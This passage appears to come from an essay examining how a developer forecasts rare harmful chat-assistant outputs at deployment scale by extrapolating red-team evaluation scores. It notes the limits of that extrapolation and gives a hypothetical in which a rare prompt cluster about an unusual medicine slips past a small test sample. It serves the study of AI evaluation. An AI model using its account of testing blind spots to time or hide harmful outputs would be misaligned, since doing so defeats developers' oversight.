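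The length of the extrapolation is another problem. Anthropic tested forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, because checking larger ones would have been too expensive. It argues that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This seems optimistic, because the ten highest of 1,000 scores cover only one order of magnitude in rarity, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and a forecast for 300 million interactions extends that line by another five and a half orders of magnitude.

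Anthropic also lists uncertainty estimates as future work. Statisticians can put error bars on a fitted line, but they would be valid only if the trend continues beyond the data and the sample includes every kind of prompt that matters.

For these reasons, forecasts seem better suited to guiding further testing than to approving a system. A developer could use one to choose which kinds of failure need a larger direct test. Anthropic also suggests tracking the highest failure probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive, which would reveal some changes in what users ask. In its experiments, testers used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. When the choice made a large difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

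A forecast can fail completely when a separate group of prompts causes most of the harm. Suppose one request in 100,000 mentions an unusual medicine, and the chat assistant gives a dangerous answer to half of those requests. That would cause about 1,500 failures in 300 million interactions. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these requests, and the scores of the other prompts may contain no sign of them. Testing 600,000 short chats directly would cost $6,000 and have a 95% chance of producing at least one of the failures.
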